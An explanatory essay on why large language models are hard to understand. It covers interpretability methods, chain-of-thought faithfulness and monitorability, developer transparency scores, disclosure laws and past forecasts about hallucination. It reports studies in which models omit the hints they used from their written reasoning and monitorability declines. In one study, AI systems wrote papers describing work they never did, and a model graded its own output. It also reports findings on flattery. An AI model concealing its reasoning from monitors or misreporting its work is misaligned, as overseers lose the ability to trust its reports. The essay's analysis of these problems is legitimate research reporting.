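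There are some signs of progress. Templeton and colleagues found that newer models could judge more accurately whether a piece of text matched a feature's description, and used Claude 3 Opus as the judge. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system that lets a model run experiments on image-processing networks instead of only reading examples. To explain a neuron, it generates or edits pictures, measures how the neuron responds, and plans its next test. For artificial neurons whose function the researchers already knew, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to those written by people.

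A more capable interpreter won't help much if it is explaining the wrong thing. When GPT-4 explained combinations of neurons instead of single neurons, its average score in one layer rose nearly fivefold. Atkinson and Feucht conclude that the hardest problems are conceptual, because researchers don't know which parts of a network to interpret or what form an explanation should take. GPT-4's most confident explanations were also often wrong, and anyone who relies on one model to explain another has to check both.

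### Models built to be understood

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against relying on explanations of opaque models in her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She reasoned that an explanation can't be entirely faithful to the model, because if it were, it would do the same job and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether the explanation is right in their case.

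Rudin argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, as many researchers assumed they must be, on much of the data that courts, banks and hospitals use, such as tables of ages, test results and past payments. In her best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to predict reoffending. A defendant could check the rules by hand.

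The autoencoder built for GPT-4 fits her warning well, since the explainable version of the model performs distinctly worse than the original. Her remedy is harder to apply to language, because nobody has found a small set of rules that can continue any paragraph, and words, unlike a column of ages in a table, have no fixed meaning.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI directly tested what a language model loses when it is designed to be interpretable. They trained small weight-sparse models, in which most parameters are zero, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest values in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

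The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the network frozen at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, few enough for a researcher to follow the whole process on paper. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

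Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. Another circuit chooses between one and two closing brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. In a long list, the average should become too weak and the model should close too few brackets, and it did. This correct prediction is much stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible description of the model's past successes would be. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

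These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability, both in training and in use. If that ratio held at larger scales, a sparse model that matched GPT-3, which dates from 2020, would take between 3 and 33 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models up to GPT-3's level, but they have had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones.

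In these experiments, the researchers made the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero parameters fixed, so the same number of connections was spread over more neurons. Unexpectedly, the network became both more capable and easier to interpret. A larger network has less need to use one neuron for several purposes, so a high parameter count doesn't make a network opaque by itself. Ordinary training doesn't use the extra neurons this way, because it doesn't reward keeping their purposes separate.

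The follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that a substantial share of the nonzero parameters in such models could be explained individually. Marcus complained in 2018 that developers could identify a parameter only by its unit and layer, which is no longer entirely true for these small models. More complicated behaviour is still hard to explain. Gao and colleagues suspect that explaining a capable model this way would produce enormous circuits, and they accept that some tasks may have no simple description.

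The method might be more useful for understanding ordinary models. In early experiments, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their internal states at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on colons and line breaks, worked less well.

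### Does the chain of thought explain the answer?

Reading a reasoning model's chain of thought seems to be a much easier way to explain its answer. Whether that explanation is true depends on the chain of thought's faithfulness, meaning how well the written steps match the process that produced the answer.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be plausible and wrong. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones digits and carrying the 1. The attribution graph showed two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. But the model gave that explanation after answering, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence what the model says.

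In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out first. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model probably hadn't depended on the reasoning. The results varied widely from task to task.

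To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On most of the tasks, larger models produced less faithful reasoning by this measure. The simplest explanation is that a larger model can often answer without written reasoning, so its answer depends less on the steps it writes. Similarly, a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can write out a justification without having used it to find the answer. If so, the drop in faithfulness depends on how hard a task is for a given model, and a large model might rely on its reasoning again when questions are harder. Lanham and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought can be faithful if developers choose the model size and the task carefully. They studied models built before developers began training models specifically to reason.

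In 2025, another Anthropic team tested such reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, it had evidently used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions, which counts against the hope that difficulty alone makes reasoning faithful.

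The hint test doesn't compare models by size, and it is demanding, since a chain of thought can omit one influence and still contain most of the reasoning. For safety, developers often need less than a full explanation. They want a reader, usually another model, to be able to tell from a model's chain of thought whether it is misbehaving. OpenAI calls this monitorability.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers published in December 2025, found that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not reduce monitorability much. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, although it used more computation in total. Like Lanham's result, this suggests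 that a smaller model has to write down reasoning that a larger one can do internally.

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. The decrease can't be attributed to size, because the sizes of Astra and its predecessors are unknown and the models were trained differently. But it does mean developers can't count on the written reasoning of newer models to stay as informative as it was in 2025.

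## How much of the opacity comes from what developers withhold?

The OpenAI researchers who tried to explain GPT-4's internal states could find out the model's size and what text it had learned from, but outsiders can't. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, which the company pre-trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. The report gives almost no other details of how the company built the model.

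OpenAI avoided disclosing GPT-4's training compute even in its graphs. One shows that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models, some of which had used a ten-thousandth of the compute, but the horizontal axis gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

The company's two reasons, competition and safety, both make some sense as reasons to withhold the training method, which could help a rival or someone who wanted to build a dangerous model. Safety is a weaker reason for hiding what kinds of text the model learned from, but a publisher could use that information in court. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion.

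### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The index measures how much developers reveal about their main foundation models, which are general-purpose models that many products can be built on. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as data, compute and money. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

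Two researchers scored each question independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. Companies could then dispute the results or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average, so a score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into replying.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the researchers found |
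| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, public documents for 6 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the new method. Companies published information in their reports that they had never released before, on an average of 16.6 questions each. In 2025, the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers also made the questions stricter and kept only nine of them unchanged. For example, a company could no longer earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as "text generation".

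So the fall from 58 to 41 doesn't mean that companies became 17 points more secretive, though some did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from October, still treats the third edition as the latest.

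Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning an average of 15% of the points. They averaged 25% for usage data, 26% for compute, 29% for the model's impact and 31% for how they acquired their training data. They did much better on acceptable-use policies (69%) and on safeguards for products built with the model (75%). Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture.

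No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. This makes benchmark scores, including those for factual accuracy, harder to trust, because a model may have seen the answers. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large set of tests, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it left that benchmark out of its results. Nobody outside the company can run the same check on the other benchmarks.

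The total score is a poor measure of how much a developer withholds on any one subject, because disclosing a whistleblower policy counts as much as disclosing the amount of training compute. Anthropic finished in the middle group in 2025 despite earning at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into its model.

### Large models that outsiders can inspect

WDIO's *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists’ concerns* reports that some scientists built their own models after Google and OpenAI refused to be more open about training data. The best-known early result was BLOOM, which an international group of more than a thousand researchers trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022. With 176 billion parameters, it was slightly larger than GPT-3. The group published the parameters, the code, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and much of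 the training text.

That openness let Kandpal and colleagues count the training documents relevant to each trivia question and compare the counts with BLOOM's accuracy. Outsiders can't repeat the study on GPT-4, but they could on Olmo 3, which is fully open, though smaller than BLOOM.

Switzerland's Apertus, which has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, is a more recent example. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a Swiss public consortium released its model's weights, data and training code. The larger version of Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 20 times as many as GPT-3's and two thirds as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

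Developers can therefore be open about models with high parameter counts or large training runs, but full release is still rare. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Most "open" models are only open-weight, so outsiders can't see the text they were trained on. On the 2025 index, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average, yet DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26.

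### What the cost of training does

The critics' best argument for a link between size and secrecy is that a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has more to lose if a rival copies the method. It also has few rivals, so customers can't easily move to a more open one. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see their investment in compute as an advantage worth hiding. They also found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

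That pattern has other possible explanations. The most compute-intensive models come from a few companies that compete directly for the same users. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points for disclosing what went into their models as the other nine did. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of those points, although neither is known for the largest training runs.

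Comparing models from one developer also suggests that size isn't the main cause of opacity. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 in 2020, when it was among the largest language models. It has also published the sizes of its open-weight gpt-oss models. But it keeps secret the size of GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family. Whether OpenAI publishes a model's size seems to depend on what it sells and how it sells it.

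Cost has a stronger effect on who can build a large model in the open. The Olmo 3 run would have cost $2.75 million and used about 10²⁴ operations. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $260 million, which few universities or non-profit laboratories could afford. Developing a model also costs more than the training run alone. IBM, one of only two companies to disclose what its model cost, estimated $10 million for an 8-billion-parameter Granite model, with $2 million spent on the final pre-training run, $4 million on data processing, and the rest on experiments and post-training.

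Size also limits who can inspect a model after its release. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fills 1,600 gigabytes, so loading it takes 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while Olmo 3 fits on one. Some of the best experiments, such as Kandpal and colleagues' test with deleted documents, require retraining a model. Hardly anyone could afford to do that with a leading model, even if its developer published everything. In this respect, the critics are right that growth makes models harder for outsiders to study.

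### What the law makes developers publish

The European Union's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. Developers must follow a template, which the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The template covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data.

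The duty to publish a summary of training content began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers have until August 2027 for older ones. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

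Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents against up to 242 criteria. The Apertus summary scored highest for transparency, at 93%, and Microsoft's scored lowest, at 33%. Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

Even a good summary can leave out most of what a model learned from. The Polish model Bielik, for example, is a modified version of a Mistral model, and Mistral had published no summary. The template also doesn't require a list of individual documents, and developers report the amount of text only in broad bands. The highest band is "more than 10 trillion" tokens, which would include all the 2026 models in the earlier table of training data, whether they used 12.5 trillion tokens or 45 trillion.

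The European Commission can demand much more information about AI models than the public sees. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that developers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request this documentation, evaluate models and order corrections. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's market access and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

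On 29 August, the European Commission used its powers under the EU AI Act to request information for the first time. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one on safety and security and one on copyright and training data. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The total number of companies without a summary could be higher, because those in the talks didn't receive this request.

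The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request is not a finding of wrongdoing. Arab 48 says the questions to the 30-odd companies were about safety and security, which conflicts with Mondaq's more detailed account.

California has two relevant laws, both in effect since January 2026. One, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must name the sources or owners and state whether the data includes copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic material. As in Europe, developers can give the amount of data as a range.

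The other, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish information about each new model and its intended uses, and the largest companies must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The act doesn't require anyone to publish a parameter count or describe the training data. Estimated from its published size and token count, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute was less than a tenth of the act's threshold.

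These laws mainly address one kind of institutional opacity, the public's ignorance of where training data came from. European regulators can now learn much more, but the public still has no right to know how large a model is or how much compute it used.

### What full disclosure would leave unexplained

Suppose Olmo 3 gives the wrong birthday for a scientist. Because the training text is public, a researcher can search it for her name. If the wrong date is there, the model probably learned the error from it. If her birthday isn't in the text, the model must have guessed. But the researcher can't tell from the text why the model gave 3 July rather than another date, or why it answered instead of abstaining.

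Retraining the model without certain documents can show that they affected an answer, but not how the network stored their contents or combined them with everything else it had learned. Finding that out would require interpretability methods, which work only partly even for researchers with full access, such as the OpenAI team that studied GPT-4.

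## How have forecasts about these problems fared?

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei set Anthropic a goal of seeing inside its models well enough by 2027 that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". Critics and developers have made many forecasts about how well people would understand language models and how often the models would be wrong, and the target dates for several have now passed.

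| Forecast | Made | Due | Fair test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: deep learning may already be near the limits of scaling | March 2022 | No date | Do larger training runs stop producing better models? | Missed |
| Marcus: bigger models are more fluent but no more trustworthy | March 2022 | No date | Do larger models in a family make fewer errors, and abstain better? | Half right |
| Marcus: GPT-4 will still hallucinate often | December 2022 | GPT-4's release | Error rates at launch | Met |
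| Marcus: no robust solution to hallucination in 2024, and more of it in 2025 | Early 2024 and January 2025 | End of each year | Error rates of the leading models | Met |
| LeCun: nobody sensible will use autoregressive models in five years | March 2023 | March 2028 | Do the most used models still write token by token? | Undecided |
| Altman: hallucination will be much better in 18 to 24 months, and people will stop talking about it | June 2023 | Mid-2025 | Error rates, and whether users still have to check | First part too vague, second missed |
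| Suleyman: hallucination largely eliminated by 2025 | June 2023 | End of 2025 at the latest | Error rates of the leading models | Missed |
| Amodei: interpretability detects most problems by 2027 (a goal) | April 2025 | End of 2027 at the latest | Share of planted flaws that auditors find | Undecided |
| Huang: models no longer hallucinate | Early 2026 | At once | Any leading model's error rate | Wrong |

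### What the critics predicted

Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of an essay he wrote for the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). In the text he wrote, more cautiously, that the field may "already be running into scaling limits" and perhaps approaching diminishing returns. Returns from scale had always been diminishing, as the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues show. Hitting a wall would mean that more compute stopped helping, which didn't happen. In 2025 GPT-4.5 still improved at least as much as the trend in older models predicted.

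Marcus was closer to right about trust. He cited a Google paper as concluding that making models like GPT-3 bigger makes them more fluent but no more trustworthy. The paper, on a chatbot called LaMDA, reported a milder result. Scale improved the quality of answers more than their safety or factual grounding, and training on human annotations and letting the model consult outside sources helped significantly. Judged by later results, Marcus was wrong if "trustworthy" means that models are accurate, and about right if it means that they abstain when they should.

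In the essay, Marcus mainly recommended building hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems. He gave no date or measure of success, and he counted AlphaGo, which combines a neural network with a traditional search program, as a hybrid. By that standard, a chatbot that runs code and searches the web is also a hybrid, and he was right. But these chatbots still rely mostly on a large neural network, which he thought would not be enough, so both sides can claim that the outcome supports them.

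His later predictions were plainer. In December 2022 he wrote that GPT-4, then unreleased, would still hallucinate often and that users could easily make it do so. OpenAI acknowledged this when it released the model, and in a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 18% of the references GPT-4 supplied were fake. In 2024 he predicted that year would bring no robust solution to hallucination. OpenAI's o1, released that December, got 44% of SimpleQA questions wrong. At the start of 2025 he expected the problem to continue. Kalai and colleagues later tested four leading models on the same questions, and all four still got more than a quarter wrong when answering normally.

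These forecasts were likely to come true, because a prediction that a problem will still exist in a year is wrong only if somebody solves it almost completely. If Marcus had predicted that error rates would stay the same, he would have been wrong.

LeCun made a riskier forecast in a debate at New York University in March 2023. He said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models, which write one token at a time and take each token as input for the next. He expected errors to compound as such models write. The forecast runs until March 2028, but the leading open models of 2026 are still autoregressive. Researchers have built alternatives, such as diffusion models that fill in many tokens at once, but none has replaced the standard design. LeCun could also argue that a model with search and a long chain of thought is no longer the kind of system he meant,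 so it would help to decide before 2028 whether such models count.

### What the developers predicted

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the chatbot company Inflection, wrote in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The SimpleQA results from late 2025 show that they weren't. The strongest evidence in his favor is OpenAI's test on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, where the share of wrong claims fell by about two thirds between GPT-4o and GPT-5's thinking model, to one in 22.

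In *Agents of action*, Suleyman later made a weaker forecast, that AI in 2025 would be "way smarter and more accurate". This one came true, though almost any progress would have satisfied it. Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of SimpleQA questions right in late 2025, compared with 47% for o1 a year earlier.

In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in Delhi that hallucination would be much less of a problem in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. Whether the first prediction came true depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The models of mid-2025 were clearly better than the ChatGPT of early 2023, but OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, gave about twice as many wrong answers on PersonQA as the older o1. The second prediction was wrong, since OpenAI researchers published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*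 in September 2025, three months after the later deadline.

Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (16 April 2024) reported a vaguer claim by a former Google researcher. OpenAI released o3 exactly a year later. The forecast may still be true in a sense that didn't help users, because it claimed only that hallucinations would be solvable, and Kalai and colleagues argue that they are avoidable in principle.

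Traders on the prediction market Manifold were more sceptical. At one point they put the chance at 8% on the question *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* They were right to doubt it, although the question's creator set no error rate that would count as fixed and planned to judge the outcome personally. Emily Bender, who is quoted in the question, said in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable" because the technology doesn't suit its proposed uses. She set no deadline, so her claim could still be proved wrong.

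Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, said in early 2026 that models no longer hallucinate. This was a claim about the present, so it could be checked immediately. A few months earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead on the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark while getting about 40% of the questions wrong.

Huang's statement isn't true of newer models either. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had nine leading systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, work on 15 open scientific problems and write up the results. About 114 of the 135 papers failed a check for scientific honesty, most often because the model described work it hadn't done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the model's logs. The exact count is doubtful because Astra did the grading. It wrote 11 of the 21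 papers it passed, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

Amodei's goal is harder to test because nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can tell whether a method detects most of them. A workable test would have one team plant flaws in a model and another look for them, counting false alarms as well as successes. Anthropic had already run such an exercise by the time of the essay. Several teams found the planted flaw, but they didn't rely on interpretability tools alone.

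Progress since then has been real, but attribution graphs and the word lists of Gurnee and colleagues are both still a long way from reliable detection. Amodei seems to have thought 2027 was ambitious, since in the same essay he bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years.

### Which published findings have expired

Critics often support their forecasts with published studies of what models get wrong. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested how long the findings of such studies hold. The two Stanford researchers repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend to see how the effect changed with release date.

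A finding counted as expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect by September 2026. For example, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the references ChatGPT gave with GPT-3.5 were fake. If the effect is that percentage, the finding would count as expired even if 11% of references were still fake.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, dropping a right answer when a user objects |
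| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing package names, hallucinating in specialist fields, falling for prompt injection |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own writing when judging, matching praise to what a user likes, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

The press reports mostly match the paper but need careful reading. Nearly half of the findings had expired, after an average life of about 16 months, as UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports in its summary of an article in *Nature*. That average can only cover the findings that did expire, whose lives ranged from a month and a half (for overthinking simple sums) to far longer. The other 28 have no end date yet, so a typical finding lasts longer than 16 months. Queen and Zou's own headline figure is that most findings had expired or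 substantially weakened within 15 months.

Only one measure of flattery increased, the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers, so a headline on the Russian site TechInsider saying that flattery has grown is only partly right. Six of the 11 findings on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception no longer held, including the well-known finding that models abandon correct answers under pressure.

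Another recent test casts doubt on that last result. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian news report, says that researchers at University College London and UNESCO asked 15 models about common climate misconceptions and then argued with their answers. Accuracy fell by 30% to 35% in all 15. The first objection was usually enough to cause the drop, even a plain "I don't think that's right". The researchers found no such effect when a user merely claimed to be a climate scientist or a sceptic.

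Both results may be correct. Queen and Zou reran particular published experiments, and a model can learn to hold firm on those without holding firm on climate science. They also note that a finding can become outdated even if the effect remains strong in some models. Developers know the famous failures and may have trained models on the prompts that exposed them, so rerunning an old experiment could make models look more reliable than they are on new questions. Queen and Zou posted their results online without peer review.

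Invented references have nearly disappeared from the newest models. When Queen and Zou reran Walters and Wilder's prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up sources, though some other models still invented them. In a blog post on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the rate for leading models as at or approaching zero.

The scientific literature contains more invented references than ever. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented ones appeared in 2025 alone. A separate audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found far fewer, 4,046 among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Topaz's team counted about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026, according to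 The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The totals differ so much that the counting method must matter a great deal, but both audits found a steep rise.

The rise doesn't mean that models got worse. Far more researchers now use them, some use old ones, and a paper typically appears 100 to 200 days after submission, so papers published in early 2026 mostly reflect the tools of 2025. A journal editor in 2025 would have seen the problem growing, but Suleyman's forecast was about the models, and the newest ones have come close to meeting it on invented references, a year late.

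### Why the forecasts went wrong

Almost none of the forecasters said how to measure whether they were right. They used terms like "largely eliminated", "fixed" and "trustworthy" without giving an error rate or naming a test. If Suleyman had predicted that by December 2025 the best model would get fewer than 5% of SimpleQA questions wrong without searching, everyone would agree that he was wrong. The 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024 had a related fault, since it defined high quality too narrowly.

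Vague claims are also easy to reinterpret later. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said that his 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The essay does discuss that, but it also lists truthfulness, reasoning and common sense among the measures on which scaling was starting to falter. The claim about AGI alone is much harder to refute, because people don't agree on what AGI is.

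The essay opens with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and his advice that hospitals stop training them. Marcus answered that not one radiologist had lost their job to it. His answer refutes the advice but doesn't settle whether the software reads scans better than radiologists do.

The tests also changed during the period the forecasts covered. In 2022 Marcus described a test that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3, about a thirsty person who poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it, then added, "You are now dead." Once newer models pass a test like that, critics look for harder questions and benchmark makers drop the easy ones, as Artificial Analysis did in October 2026. A model can therefore improve for years while its published failure rate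 stays high. Developers can also overstate a model's ability by citing a test on which it already scores near the maximum.

Slow publication adds to the confusion, because a critic who relies on studies of old models will expect too little of the next one. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, lists how old the tested models were when each study appeared. The newest model in one study of finance exams was 21 days old, but in several other studies it was well over 400 days old. Turner cites an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes other studies with the same problem.

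Many of the forecasters also treated separate problems as one. Marcus summed up the scaling laws as a case for gathering more data, although Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most extra compute on larger models. He then attributed false answers, weak reasoning and poor common sense to the same limits of scaling. LeCun traced unreliability to a single design choice. Suleyman and Altman predicted when hallucination would shrink, as if general progress would reduce it, but o3 hallucinated more than o1 despite being more capable.

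Queen and Zou's results are hard to explain by a single cause. The failures that vanished were mostly of ability, such as counting letters or doing arithmetic in an unfamiliar base, while those that persisted or grew mostly concern a model's preferences and judgment. Developers can fix failures of ability with better training or a calculator, but a model that has learned from people's approval may keep flattering them however capable it becomes. Interpretability has developed differently, through new methods such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. A forecaster in 2022 who knew the exact size of 2026's models would still have had little idea how often they would abstain from answering or how well anyone could explain them.
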